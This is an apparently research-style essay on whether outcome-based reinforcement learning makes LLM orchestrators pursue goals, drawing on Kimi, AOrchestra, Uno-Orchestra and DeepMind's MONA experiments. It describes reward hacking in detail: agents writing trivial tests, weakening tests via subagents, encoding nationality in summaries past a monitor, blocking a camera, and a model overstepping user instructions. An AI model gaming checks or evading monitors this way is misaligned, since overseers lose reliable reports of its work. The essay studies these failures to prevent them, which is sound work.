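Moonshot AI released K2.6 in April 2026 and still credits PARL for K2.6's orchestration. It describes the same three rewards, with the same fading weights. The main change is scale, from 100 subagents to 300 and from 1,500 tool calls to more than 4,000.

It is less clear how Moonshot AI trained K3, released in July 2026, to orchestrate subagents. The launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), describes no reward for orchestration, although one of its examples has more than 20 subagents working at the same time on gravitational-wave data. In a statement published by the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 as *Kimi K3开放日*, Moonshot lists general reasoning, general agents and coding agents as the three areas of training after pretraining on text, with no separate area for orchestration. Moonshot may have kept PARL unchanged, or made orchestration part of its general agent training.

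The amount of practice has grown. *一百万Token之外，Kimi K3开始学习“暂停”* (许, 2026) reports that Moonshot created about 51.2 million sandboxes for K3 from about 1.5 million different templates. Sandboxes are isolated temporary computers in which an agent can install software and run tests. The variety matters because, according to the argument for goal pursuit, habits become less useful as tasks become more varied. But the sandbox count combines training and evaluation, and it does not include the length of each run. Moonshot has also not fully published K3's training data, reward models or training process.

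Moonshot AI lists "excessive proactiveness" among K3's limitations. It says K3 may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf when it meets a small problem or an unclear request, because its training puts particular emphasis on long and difficult tasks. It advises developers who need firm boundaries to write them into the prompt. Developers rarely link long tasks in training to a model overstepping its instructions, but this warning is only one paragraph long and includes no measurements or comparison with a model trained on shorter tasks. A model could behave this way because it is pursuing a result, or because it has learned that stopping to ask rarely earns a reward.

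### Product scale and training scale

The figures of 1,500 and 4,000 tool calls describe what the product can do, and Moonshot may not have trained the orchestrator on runs of that size. Zhang treats the figures as reports about deployment that nobody has independently confirmed.

These totals also come more from running many subagents than from long chains of steps. Divided evenly, 4,000 calls among 300 subagents is about 13 each, and 1,500 among 100 is 15. Moonshot AI reports 15 steps for the main agent, which is also the limit it set for the orchestrator on BrowseComp. One step can start many subagents, so the number of delegation calls may be much higher. But an orchestrator gets practice in preparing for later steps from decisions that each depend on the one before, and a chain of 15 such decisions is far shorter than "4,000 steps" suggests.

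OpenAI and Anthropic disclose less about their training. OpenAI presents its Codex app as a command center for software agents that work in parallel. Anthropic documents the subagents in Claude Code and has described how sixteen copies of Claude built a C compiler together. Zhang found that, as of May 2026, neither company had disclosed whether it uses reinforcement learning to train the coordination itself. Good coordination doesn't prove that they do, because it can also come from prompts or from training a single agent on long tasks.

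Liu and colleagues wrote in late September 2026 that orchestrators still largely rely on hand-written logic and prompts. They propose an alternative, so they have some reason to emphasize this. Even if they are right, an orchestrator without special training may carry over what it learned from outcome rewards on single-agent tasks.

### How close practice comes to the pure case

Once both bonus weights reach zero, Kimi K2.5's training is close to training on final outcomes alone. The orchestrator gets one reward for the whole run, and a delegation affects that reward only by affecting the result. The first premise of the argument for goal pursuit therefore holds for at least one real system. Using graders that judge quality does not change this, and even the early bonuses are part of the single reward for the run.

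The fit is worse in other respects. The tasks favor one strategy, the known chains of decisions are short, and E³-Orch's orchestrator has to weigh success against cost. Nobody outside OpenAI and Anthropic can tell whether the most widely used orchestrators were trained in a similar way.

Outcome training may also affect the finished model indirectly. According to *Kimi K3*, a summary of the technical report in the newsletter arxiviq, Moonshot first used reinforcement learning to produce specialists for different kinds of task and levels of effort. It then trained a single model on that model's own attempts, with a reward based on what the matching specialist would do. In this last stage, the final result of a task affects the model only through the specialist's earlier training.

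## What imitating single delegation calls selects for

An orchestrator that learns by copying gets no score, so the result of a task can affect it only through whoever produced or chose the recordings. In Kimi K3's case, results affected the model through the specialists. The simplest case is copying a single recorded delegation call from a demonstrator whose results nobody checked.

### The loss for one recorded call

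To fine-tune an orchestrator, *AOrchestra* uses the standard way of copying recorded actions, which researchers call behavior cloning. Written as a loss, a number that training pushes down, the objective is:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(a^{*}_t \mid s^{*}_t)$$

The symbols are the same as in the policy-gradient update, and the asterisks mark the demonstrator's recorded actions and situations. In AOrchestra, each action is either a delegation call or the decision to finish with an answer.

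If the model gives a recorded search call a probability of 0.5, that call adds about 0.69 to the loss. At a probability of 0.9 it adds about 0.11.

Each term in the loss takes the earlier steps from the recording. Suppose the demonstrator in the billing repair first asks a subagent for the exact file paths and line numbers, which makes the next call, the edit, easy to write. The loss for the editing call measures how well the model predicts that call, given the subagent's report. The report is fixed text, so training can't improve this prediction by changing the search request, and the request gets no credit for making the edit easier.

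Changing the end of the recording also doesn't affect a search call's weight in the imitation loss, which is 1 whether the run passes or fails the final tests. In the reinforcement learning update for the repair job, the call had a weight of +0.75 if its run passed and −0.25 if it failed.

The terms do affect one another inside the model. While it processes an early part of a recording, a language model can compute something that helps it predict a later part, and training strengthens such computations. But the later part is already in the recording, so this effect doesn't train the model to write a different search request.

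### Consequence-blind training

*Simulators* (Janus, 2022), by a pseudonymous writer on language models, describes training a model to predict text as consequence-blind, and training an orchestrator to predict recorded delegation calls is a case of this. If a model valued correct prediction as a goal, one would expect it to make the text around it easier to predict, improve itself and resist being shut down. Such an orchestrator might order the same search every time to make its later calls more predictable. Janus argues that training does not select for this behavior, because the data supplies the context at every step and the model's own outputs never become actions whose consequences are evaluated.

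This is a claim about the training signal. It leaves open whether the trained model will take consequences into account when it acts.

### Copying a demonstrator that pursues a goal

One objection is that the demonstrators pursue goals, so a faithful copy of them will too. Janus accepts this and argues that a model trained only to predict can simulate agents with any objective, at any skill level up to the limit of its own ability.

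Gemini 3 Flash supplied AOrchestra's recordings, so its behavior shows what a model trained on them could copy. *AOrchestra* includes a log of Gemini working on a question from GAIA, a test of research questions that take several steps to answer. The question was how many of twelve zodiac figures in a museum exhibition have a visible hand. In its first delegation call, Gemini suggested catalog numbers that turned out to belong to unrelated drawings, and in its second it told the next subagent not to use them. The fifth subagent ran out of time after finding that the snake's hands were hidden in its sleeves, and Gemini passed this on in the sixth call. By the seventh, Gemini suspected that the answer was eleven, but it ordered further checks on the other figures before giving that answer, which was correct.

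This fits the definition of goal pursuit fairly well, because the method changed after each report while the intended result stayed the same. A model trained on many such runs has to predict what follows a wrong guess or a partial finding. It could predict some of these calls by learning to order another search after every failure, but to predict which lead the next call will follow, it needs some grasp of the run's purpose.

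AOrchestra fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on about 2,000 of Gemini's runs. With Gemini subagents, the orchestrator's score on GAIA rose from 57.0% to 68.5% (94 to 113 of 165 questions). It also made 56% more attempts, which the paper takes as a sign of stronger long-horizon problem solving.

That reading is generous, because Gemini tends to spend a lot as an orchestrator, and a good copy of it would too, whether or not it had learned what the extra attempts were for. The average cost of a question rose from $0.36 to $0.68, close to the $0.79 that Gemini costs in the same role. The orchestrator's prompt also tells it to keep reviewing the results and delegating the remaining work until the results suffice. The developers did not test how the orchestrator behaves without those instructions, or whether the extra attempts came where they were useful.

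Imitation and reward put different limits on the goal pursuit they train. Janus thinks a simulated character's goals are in the text, and that the same network would just as readily produce a character with the opposite goals. This is less reassuring for an orchestrator, because fine-tuning on thousands of runs by one demonstrator makes that character the usual output. But the imitation loss still doesn't favor going further than the demonstrator did. If the demonstrator asks for permission before touching the final tests, the model lowers its loss by asking too, even when asking makes failure more likely.

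### Keeping only the successful runs

Another objection is that the recordings may already be partly selected by outcome. Developers don't usually want an orchestrator to copy failures, so they may keep only successful runs.

The mathematics bears this out. Take the policy-gradient update from the repair job, but leave out the subtraction of the average reward, which researchers call the baseline. With a reward $R_i$ of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the failed runs vanish from the sum:

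$$g_{\text{RL}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t}) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i:\,R_i=1}\ \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})$$

Now suppose the developers throw away the failures and train the model to imitate the $N_+$ runs that succeeded. The step that lowers the imitation loss, averaged over those runs, is:

$$g_{\text{imit}} = \frac{1}{N_+}\sum_{i:\,R_i=1}\ \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t}) \qquad\text{so}\qquad g_{\text{RL}} = \frac{N_+}{N}\, g_{\text{imit}}$$

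The two steps point in the same direction and differ only in size, by a factor equal to the share of runs that succeeded. In the repair job that share is two out of eight, so imitation with a quarter of the learning rate would make the same update. Putting the baseline back doesn't change the expected direction.

The loss looks the same as before, but the search call now enters it only if the tests passed four delegations later. The filter therefore makes training depend on consequences again, with a horizon that covers the whole run.

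The result depends on where the runs came from. The two gradients match when the current model generated the attempts. If the trainer goes over the same successful runs many times, the model moves away from the version that produced them, and the later steps amount to copying a filtered snapshot of that version. If someone else produced the runs, the filter selects what worked for them. For example, a strong demonstrator might write vague search requests and still succeed because it can sort through a long, muddled report. A weaker orchestrator that copies those requests may get reports it can't use. Reinforcement learning on the weaker orchestrator's own runs would discourage the vague requests, but filtered imitation of the demonstrator would not.

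### How a shortcut spreads

Suppose the demonstrators respond to the broken billing program in one of two ways. In 90% of runs they take the careful route of correcting the code, which passes the final tests 60% of the time. In the other 10% they take the shortcut of having a subagent weaken the tests, which always results in a pass.

Plain imitation keeps these proportions. If $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the careful route, the average loss for this choice is

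$$-0.9\log p - 0.1\log(1-p)$$

which is smallest at $p = 0.9$. The model therefore learns to take the shortcut in 10% of runs. If the developers then sampled new runs from the copy and retrained it on all of them, the share would stay at 10%, apart from random drift.

With a filter it grows. Out of 1,000 runs, 540 careful ones and all 100 shortcuts pass. The shortcut makes up 100 of the 640 surviving runs, or 15.6%, and a model that copies those runs exactly will use it that often. If the developers sample from this new model, keep the successes and retrain, the share goes up again. When $q$ is the shortcut's present share, the next one is

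$$q' = \frac{q}{q + 0.6\,(1-q)}$$

| Rounds of filtering and retraining | Runs that use the shortcut | Runs that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 64% |
| 1 | 16% | 66% |
| 2 | 24% | 69% |
| 3 | 34% | 74% |
| 4 | 46% | 78% |
| 5 | 59% | 84% |

The odds of a shortcut grow by a factor of about 1.67 (1/0.6) each round, and after ten rounds the share of shortcuts would be about 95%. A developer who watched only the pass rate would see steady improvement.

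How fast this happens depends on how much better the shortcut works. If the careful route passed 95% of the time, the shortcut's share would reach only about 13% after five rounds. The filter can also only select behavior that occurs, so if no demonstrator weakened a test and the model never tried it, the shortcut's share would stay at zero, however well it would have worked.

This arithmetic would be the same whether the orchestrator aimed to pass the tests or only had two habits, one of which happened to survive the filter more often.

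The loop can also close without anyone planning it. *Why simulator AIs want to be active inference AIs* describes a model that finds a very good explanation of a formula. People who learn the explanation repeat it in papers and blogs, the next model trains on those texts, and training reinforces whatever computation produces the explanation. The same could happen to a style of delegation if developers publish the runs that went well. This selection is slow and depends on what people find worth copying, but it works even when every model in the chain learns only by prediction.

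### What AOrchestra and Uno-Orchestra selected

AOrchestra's fine-tuning is close to plain imitation. Gemini produced the 2,000 runs on TaskCraft, a set of automatically generated tasks. *AOrchestra* calls such recordings expert runs but describes no step that removes failed runs.

The same developers did use outcomes in a separate experiment, but to change the orchestrator's instructions rather than its weights. In each of five rounds, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read six runs with their success rates and costs, then rewrote the best version of the instructions so far. Accuracy on GAIA rose from 72.1% to 75.2%, while the average cost fell from $0.70 to $0.57. Copying Gemini had nearly doubled the cost, because the imitation loss did not include cost. However, the two experiments began with different orchestrators, and the accuracy gain from the rewritten instructions was only five questions.

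Outcomes had a larger part in the data for another system. Cui, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Uno-Orchestra*, trained a 7-billion-parameter orchestrator that either answers a question itself or divides it into subtasks and chooses a worker model for each. The workers are nine commercial models whose weights stay fixed. The developers prepared the data in four steps:

1. An untrained orchestrator tried each task up to three times, and the developers dropped the tasks it solved.
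2. A stronger teacher tried the rest, also up to three times. A verifier, which is a program that checks the final answer, marked each run as right or wrong.
3. Runs that passed became examples to imitate. Tasks that the teacher failed went into a pool for reinforcement learning.
4. Still stronger models tried the failed tasks again, and their successes moved more tasks into the imitation set.

This left 61,201 runs to imitate and 2,976 unsolved tasks. Outcomes also influenced the teacher. GPT-4o sorted the teacher's failed runs by cause, and the developers added an instruction to the teacher's prompt for each common cause.

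In the second stage, the orchestrator made eight attempts at each unsolved task and learned from its own results. Cui and colleagues note that both stages adjust the same tokens, the ones the orchestrator writes, but with different objectives. They measured the share of questions answered correctly on the first attempt, averaged over 13 tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge, reading and tool use.

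| Version of the orchestrator | Correct on the first attempt |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 48.1% |
| After imitating successful teacher runs | 61.3% |
| After reinforcement learning with one score per run | 74.5% |
| With branching attempts, credit for single turns and small extra rewards | 77.0% |

Imitation and the first form of reinforcement learning each added 13.2 points, but the two gains are not directly comparable. Reinforcement learning started from the imitation-trained model and used tasks that the teacher could not solve, so the second gain reflects new data and further training as well as a new objective. The reinforcement learning score also counted the cost of the run. The comparison does not include a version that kept imitating its own successes, which would have shown how much of the second gain came from repeating the selection.

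In 4.4% of the imitation data, the orchestrator's own check finds a problem, and it writes a new plan to address it. Cui and colleagues report that reinforcement learning amplified this behavior more than any other, which is the most relevant result for goal pursuit, but they don't say by how much. The shortcut in the table was also rare before it spread, though this behavior is useful. The unsolved tasks probably required more repairs anyway, and the full method lists a repair indicator among its small extra rewards, so the orchestrator may have earned reward simply for making repairs.

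Cui and colleagues also conclude that the orchestrator takes a shortcut by exploiting the worker models' brand names whenever it can. They normally hid these names during reinforcement learning and reshuffled the labels in every episode. When they left the names visible, accuracy rose by less than a point in each area, but the cost per question rose from $0.16 to $0.82. Presumably the orchestrator sent more work to expensive models with good reputations, since cost had only a small weight in the score.

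### Where the line lies

An orchestrator that had "only supervised training" may still have learned from outcomes, if the result of a run affected how strongly the model learned the calls in it. This apparently didn't happen with AOrchestra's fine-tuned orchestrator, so any goal pursuit in its delegation came from Gemini, the prompt or the small model's earlier training.

In Uno-Orchestra's imitation stage, outcomes decided which runs the model copied, but those runs came from other models, and the orchestrator did not go on to generate new runs for another round. This corresponds to the step from 10% to 16% in the billing example. The later rounds in that example require the orchestrator to learn from its own attempts, as Uno-Orchestra did in its second stage and as Kimi K2.5 did when it learned to direct subagents. From then on, each update favors whatever helps this orchestrator succeed,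 including steps that help only several delegations later.

What the filter checks determines how far in the future the effects it selects for can be. A reviewer who approved or rejected each search request before anyone carried it out would also be selecting, but helping the final tests pass would not make a request more likely to be approved unless the reviewer had foreseen that effect.

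## Experiments that shorten the optimisation horizon

Outcome training differs from plain imitation in two ways. Results affect the update, and they count up to the end of the episode. If an outcome-trained orchestrator pursues goals and an imitator doesn't, either difference could be the reason. Scoring each request on its own is one way to separate them, because the orchestrator still learns from scores on its own actions, but later scores don't affect how earlier actions are reinforced.

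*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) builds a training method on this idea and compares it with ordinary reinforcement learning. The name stands for myopic (short-sighted) optimization with non-myopic approval. In the main comparison, both methods used the same rewards and differed only in horizon. The researchers designed the method to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high score through two or more steps that only work together. Such a hack requires an instrumental step, so the comparison also tests whether a longer horizon teaches instrumental steps.

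### Ordinary and myopic objectives

An ordinary reinforcement learner looks for the action with the highest total of present and future rewards:

$$\pi(s_i) = \arg\max_a \Big( r(s_i,a) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j,\pi(s_j))\Big]\Big)$$

- $s_i$ is the situation at step $i$, and $\pi(s_i)$ is the action the agent chooses there.
- $\arg\max_a$ means "the action $a$ that makes the expression in brackets largest".
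- $r(s_i,a)$ is the reward for taking action $a$ in that situation.
- The sum adds up the rewards of all later steps until the last one, $T$, with the discount factor $\gamma$ as before.
- $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the ways events could unfold.

A myopic learner drops the sum, which is the same as setting $\gamma$ to 0:

$$\pi(s_i) = \arg\max_a\; r(s_i,a)$$

Since this would give the search call in the billing repair nothing to learn from, MONA adds a second reward:

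$$\pi(s_i) = \arg\max_a \big( r^{I}(s_i,a) + r^{A}(s_i,a) \big)$$

$r^I$ is the immediate reward, and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person or another model, and must judge the action without using its actual consequences.

To train a language model this way, the developers collect complete runs, cut them into one-step episodes, and apply the usual policy-gradient update to those episodes. The trained model can still carry out a long plan, but it learns which plans are good from the overseer's approval rather than from their results.

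### The theorem and one delegation call

Farquhar and colleagues prove a theorem about control incentives. An agent has a control incentive over something if it could get more reward by controlling that thing directly. In a diagram with arrows for every influence, the incentive exists when a path runs from the agent's action, through the thing in question, to a reward that the objective counts. Ordinary training creates such a path to every later state and reward:

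$$a_i \rightarrow s_i \rightarrow s_{i+1} \rightarrow \cdots \rightarrow s_j \rightarrow r_j$$

In this diagram, $s_i$ is the state that action $a_i$ directly affects. Under MONA, the objective for $a_i$ counts only $r^I_i$ and $r^A_i$, so the agent has a control incentive over $s_i$ and those two rewards, but not over any later state or reward.

An orchestrator trained on outcomes has an incentive to write the search request in a way that influences the report, the edits, the test run and the final score, including by making it easier to weaken the tests later. Under MONA, the request can earn reward only through its immediate effect and the overseer's opinion of it. The orchestrator still has a reason to make the request look better than it is.

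The theorem concerns what the objective rewards, and a model may fail to learn this or may learn something else. Its protection also depends on what counts as a step. Farquhar and colleagues end a step when the agent receives a reward or a response it can react to, so a whole delegation call is one step for the orchestrator, even if the subagent takes a hundred actions before it reports back. They advise keeping steps well below the size at which an agent could do unacceptable damage in one step. A request to repair the entire billing program would be hard to reconcile with that advice, but a request to list the files that calculate due dates would easily fit it.

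### Writing tests that are easy to pass

Both experiments with language models used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 model, and two-step episodes. The first imitates a situation in which developers depend on the model to help check its own work. The model reads a short programming problem, writes ten tests for it, and then writes the code.

A frozen copy of Gemini rates the tests for validity and correctness, but its instructions don't mention how much of the problem the tests cover. The reward for the code is the share of the model's own tests that it passes, minus a small penalty for length. The reward for the tests has a tenth of the weight of the code reward.

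To see what the horizon changes, suppose the rater scores thorough tests at 0.95 and trivial ones at 0.90, and the code passes 70% of the thorough tests and all of the trivial ones.

| Tests | Reward for the tests | Reward for the code | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.095 | 0.70 | 0.795 |
| Trivial | 0.090 | 1.00 | 1.090 |

Ordinary training updates the test-writing step using the total reward, which strongly favours trivial tests, whereas MONA uses only the first reward, which slightly favours thorough ones.

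The real runs gave the same result across ten random seeds. Ordinary training produced high rewards but poor code, as measured by separate tests that the model never saw, while MONA produced lower rewards and better code. On a list-sorting problem after about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent called Python's sorting function, which takes eight more characters and therefore lowers the reward by 0.016.

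Writing an easy test is an instrumental step, since it helps the agent only when it later writes the code. Both agents tried such tests during training, but only the ordinary agent learned to rely on them. This is good evidence that the longer horizon caused the behavior, but much weaker evidence of goal pursuit. Late in training, the ordinary agent settled on repeating one test ten times and returning a constant, which could be a habit that happened to score well on these problems. Giving the agent tests written by someone else would have been one way to check whether it was.

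There is also some doubt about why MONA did so well. Filan (2025), who hosts the AI safety podcast AXRP, pointed out to David Lindner, one of MONA's developers, that a rater scoring only correctness would give trivial tests full marks too, so MONA would have no reason to avoid them. Lindner replied that the rater probably favored more comprehensive tests without being told to, and that this was probably the main reason the MONA agent didn't write trivial ones. The developers had not run a version that rewarded correctness alone. Both methods used the same rater, so the objection doesn't undermine the finding that the horizon had an effect. But a short horizon only removes the reward for laying groundwork, and something else has to make the groundwork at least slightly unattractive.

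The developers also told the model in its prompt that it was a "bad programmer", because Gemini already solved such problems too well to leave room for improvement. They think this statement affected what the model tried during training. Without it, ordinary training still led to the trick with the tests, while the MONA agent learned nothing new.

### Loan decisions

In the second experiment, the model reviewed invented loan applications. It first summarized an application, then accepted or rejected the applicant based only on the summary. A monitor penalized summaries that discussed the applicant's nationality.

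Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that the correct decision matched the applicant's cash flow in 70% of cases and their nationality in every case. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

In five runs with different seeds, ordinary training exceeded this limit although the monitor almost never objected. MONA roughly reached the limit but did not pass it. The developers then changed only the nationality in each application. The ordinary agent's performance fell sharply, while the MONA agent's stayed the same. The ordinary agent had therefore learned to write summaries that served its own later decision, contrary to the purpose of the first step.

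The researchers also had a frozen model make the decisions from the agent's summaries. Early in ordinary training, much of the gain remained after this swap, so the agent was mostly exploiting how an untrained reader would react. Later, the agent did better with its own decisions than with the frozen model's, which suggests that its summarising and decision-making had adapted to each other.

### The camera and the boxes

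The third environment has longer episodes but no language model. An agent moves on a four-by-four grid with two boxes and is meant to push only one into a hole. Each box in the hole adds 1 to the reward, each step subtracts 0.01, and an episode lasts at most 50 steps. A camera watches the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. But if the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can put both boxes in the hole and earn 1 for each. For example, an intended solution that takes 6 steps earns 0.94, while blocking the camera and taking 20 steps earns 1.80.

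Here the developers could set the horizon to any length from one step to the full episode. They took the approval from an agent that solves the task as intended. With accurate approval, a horizon of one step led to the intended behavior, and longer horizons made agents more likely to block the camera. When the developers added random errors to the approval, agents with the shortest horizons often failed, but those with horizons in a middle range still did well without blocking the camera. In a version where blocking the camera took two or three boxes, longer horizons remained safe, because agents need a longer horizon to benefit from hacks that take more preparation.

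*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports final rates for neural-network agents, taken from data that DeepMind released. Ordinary training ended with 91.5% reward hacking and 7.7% intended behavior, while MONA ended with 0.0% reward hacking and 99.9% intended behavior.

Farquhar and colleagues also applied MONA to an agent that already blocked the camera every time. MONA trained the behavior out in about as many steps as an untrained agent needed to learn the task. It must therefore have changed which behavior training reinforced, rather than working only because agents with short horizons rarely come across the camera trick.

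Reward doesn't always change smoothly with the optimisation horizon. Farquhar and colleagues construct a small decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 and an agent that looks two steps ahead earns −91, because the path that looks better in the medium term ends badly. An agent with a short horizon can also take the first half of a long hack by accident, if that half looks good for other reasons. For this reason, they offer no proof that MONA rules out any class of reward hacks.

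### Approval that depends on results

The optimisation horizon is only part of the explanation, because approval can carry information about results. In another version of the loan experiment, a frozen model read each summary and made the decision, and the trainer used the result as approval for the summary. Training still optimised only one step at a time, and the trained agent had no later step of its own to prepare for, but it learned to write summaries that led the frozen model to decide by nationality.

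This matters for orchestrators because their subagents are often frozen, as Kimi's were. Freezing stops the subagents from learning to cooperate in a hack, but the loan result suggests that an orchestrator can still learn to word its requests so that a frozen subagent does something the developers didn't intend.

The same applies to credit for single decisions. E³-Orch's scores for each milestone and plan look like step-by-step feedback, but they depend on results from the end of the run, so the horizon remains long. Farquhar and colleagues rank kinds of approval roughly from safest to least safe. The list below applies their ranking to the search call.

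| How the overseer scores the search request | What the orchestrator can gain by hacking |
|---|---|
| Imagines finishing the repair personally and asks whether the search would help | Very little, but good plans that the overseer couldn't finish get no credit |
| Predicts how useful the search will be if the orchestrator continues | Little, as long as the overseer has to see why it helps |
| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | Credit for hacks that the predictor foresees and the overseer doesn't recognize |
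| Finishes the repair personally in a simulation and uses the score | Credit for nudging the overseer into completing a hack |
| Lets the orchestrator finish in a simulation and uses the score | Nearly everything that ordinary training rewards |
| Lets the orchestrator finish the real job and uses the score | The same as under ordinary training |

The developers expect the second kind to be the right choice in many cases, and they used it in their main experiments. In the interview, Filan said it could fail when an AI delegates a task to another optimizer, such as a program, a company or a person. The overseer may be able to tell that this optimizer will meet its specification, but not how. Lindner agreed that approving the handover brings the outcome reward forward, because the overseer approves in advance whatever method achieves the specified result.

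An overseer of the billing repair would make this mistake by approving the request "get the final tests to pass" because the editing subagent usually succeeds. That approval would also allow the subagent to weaken the tests. Asking it to correct a particular calculation and leave the tests alone would be safer, but only if the overseer knows enough about the program to judge the instruction.

Filan also raised Richard Ngo's older objection that a person who approves the first paragraph of a book because they imagine the finished book selling well may not notice that it is turning into propaganda. Lindner accepted that the best possible strategy under myopic training could still be a long-term hack like this. He thought training was unlikely to find it, because the early steps of a hack usually look strange to an overseer. His reply is plausible for the camera and for a test repeated ten times,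 but less convincing for an ordinary-looking delegation call, where the strange part happens inside the subagent.

### What a short horizon costs

By design, MONA usually earns less of the measured reward than ordinary training. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the loss with move 37 in the Go program AlphaGo's second game against the champion Lee Sedol, which looked like a mistake to experts but turned out to be brilliant. Overseers who couldn't see its value would not have approved it. Because of this loss, and because reward hacking is still fairly easy to detect and fix, they didn't recommend MONA for the systems of 2025.

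A MONA agent should still do better than an imitator. The MONA paper proves that if the approval for an action equals the reward an expert would earn after it, the agent earns at least as much as the expert. In the repair job, an imitator copies the search request the expert would have written, while a MONA orchestrator writes the request that would leave the expert in the best position to finish. Imitation, single-step approval and outcome training therefore lie on a scale, and developers can choose points in between.

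Good approval may be hard to obtain, however. Heath replaced the perfect overseer in the camera task with simple models that learned to predict intended and hacked behavior. The best run showed no reward hacking, but only 11.9% intended behavior. This isn't much reassurance, because an agent that mostly fails has little opportunity to hack. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and mostly reports single runs.

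MONA also doesn't prevent some hacks. In the coding experiment, the model sometimes wrote code that recognized each test input and printed the expected answer. This hack takes a single step, so a short horizon doesn't discourage it, and the developers relied on the length penalty instead. MONA doesn't remove aims that a model acquired elsewhere either. If developers give a model a character that favors long-term schemes, it may carry them out even though its reinforcement learning never rewarded them.

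### From two steps to long delegation chains

The experiments directly support the first premise of the argument for goal pursuit. With the same model and the same rewards, letting later rewards affect earlier actions was enough to produce early actions that served later ones. Training a model to imitate single delegation calls does not have this effect unless someone selects the recordings by outcome.

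They support the second premise only for short chains. The chains had two steps, far fewer than the 15 successive decisions Kimi's orchestrator made on BrowseComp, and the language models in the ordinary condition received a reward after each step. An orchestrator that receives one score at the end has the same incentive to prepare for later steps, but a much weaker signal for learning how to do so.

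A fourth environment suggests that this difference could matter. Two agents competed in a series of auctions, and each could outbid the other in exactly half of them. They would have earned the most over a whole episode by taking turns to win at a very low price. Ordinary training counted the rewards from all the auctions, while MONA counted one auction at a time, so Farquhar and colleagues expected only the ordinary agents to learn to cooperate. Those agents found ways to cooperate and earned more when they did, but they went back to bidding up to their limits, as the MONA agents did. The researchers call the result inconclusive. They suspect that learning was too difficult because both agents were changing at once and the episodes were much longer. Kimi's frozen subagents avoid the problem of agents changing at once, but not the problem of long episodes.

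Later work on longer tasks doesn't vary the training horizon. *SpecBench* (2026) tested already trained coding agents and measured reward hacking as a gap that reached 21 percentage points on projects under 10,000 lines of code and 100 points on projects over 25,000. The paper attributes the trend mainly to the growing number of parts that have to work together, and found less hacking in more capable models. A model trained only on short tasks might show the same pattern.

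*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, argues that rewarding only the final state leaves the intermediate steps of long tasks unconstrained and lets agents find shortcuts. This argument is consistent with the MONA results but does not independently test them. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) leaves multi-turn training to future work but predicts that models trained this way may exploit rewards through a series of actions.

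Lengthening a delegation chain therefore creates more opportunities for preparatory actions to increase the final reward, but makes it harder for training to identify which actions did so. MONA's two-step experiments measured the first effect when the second was small, and the auctions may show what happens when the second is large.

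## How episode length limits what the training rewards

Preparation is worthwhile only if enough of the job remains to benefit from it. Suppose the orchestrator in the billing repair has a list of separate bugs to fix. Each bug normally takes two delegations, one to edit the code and one to test the edit by hand. The orchestrator could first use three delegations to build a reusable testing tool. The editing subagent could then check its own work, so each bug would take only one delegation.

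| Bugs left | Delegations without the tool | Delegations with the tool | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 5 | −1 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 10 | 20 | 13 | 7 |
| 30 | 60 | 33 | 27 |

Building the tool is a mistake with two bugs left and a bargain with thirty.

A reward for the final result doesn't by itself reflect these savings. With unlimited delegations, the orchestrator can fix all thirty bugs with or without the tool and gets a reward of 1 either way. With a limit of 40 delegations, it could fix all thirty with the tool but only twenty without it, so it would pass the final tests only by building the tool. A penalty for each delegation, like the cost reward in E³-Orch, would also favor the tool.

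Where an episode ends also affects what training rewards. Suppose the trainer penalizes delegations, splits the thirty-bug project into fifteen episodes of two bugs each, and deletes all files between episodes. An orchestrator that built the tool in every episode would use 75 delegations for the project instead of 60, so training would discourage building it. If the files were kept between episodes, building the tool once, in the first episode, would save 27 delegations over the whole project, but the first episode would still use one more delegation than necessary. If the update for the building call counted only that episode, training would still discourage building the tool.

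A discount factor below 1 can also make the horizon shorter than the episode. With a factor of 0.7 per bug, all the future savings together would come, even in an endless project, to

$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} 0.7^{k} = \frac{0.7}{1-0.7} \approx 2.3$$

delegations, which is less than the three that the tool costs. The orchestrator would learn to skip the tool however many bugs there were. Since trainers of language models usually don't discount, the end of the episode is normally the limit that matters.

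### Four measures of length

A "long" run can be long in four ways.

| Measure | What it counts | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator decisions | Steps the orchestrator takes itself, one after another | How many later choices an early choice can prepare for |
| Total subagent steps | Everything that all the subagents do | The amount of work and its cost |
| Clock time | Hours or days from the first action to the reward | What people and other systems can do before the reward arrives |
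| Duration of the consequences | How long an action goes on having effects | How much happens after the reward |

For an agent working alone, more decisions usually mean more steps and more hours. With delegation, these three need not rise together. Kimi's developers published a run in which K2.5 turned 24 hours of video game recordings into a web page. The orchestrator started 41 subagents in two decisions, first launching 32 at once, with one for each video, and later adding nine to cut clips.

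The best-known figures for Kimi's swarm mix two of these measures. Moonshot AI gives K2.6 up to 4,000 steps and has its main agent oversee 15. The 4,000 is a total for the whole swarm, since Moonshot AI's model description, *Kimi K2.6*, has 300 subagents executing 4,000 coordinated steps. A news article in The Decoder, *Open-weight Kimi K2.6 takes on GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6*, instead gives each subagent 4,000 steps, which would total 1.2 million and doesn't fit Moonshot's account.

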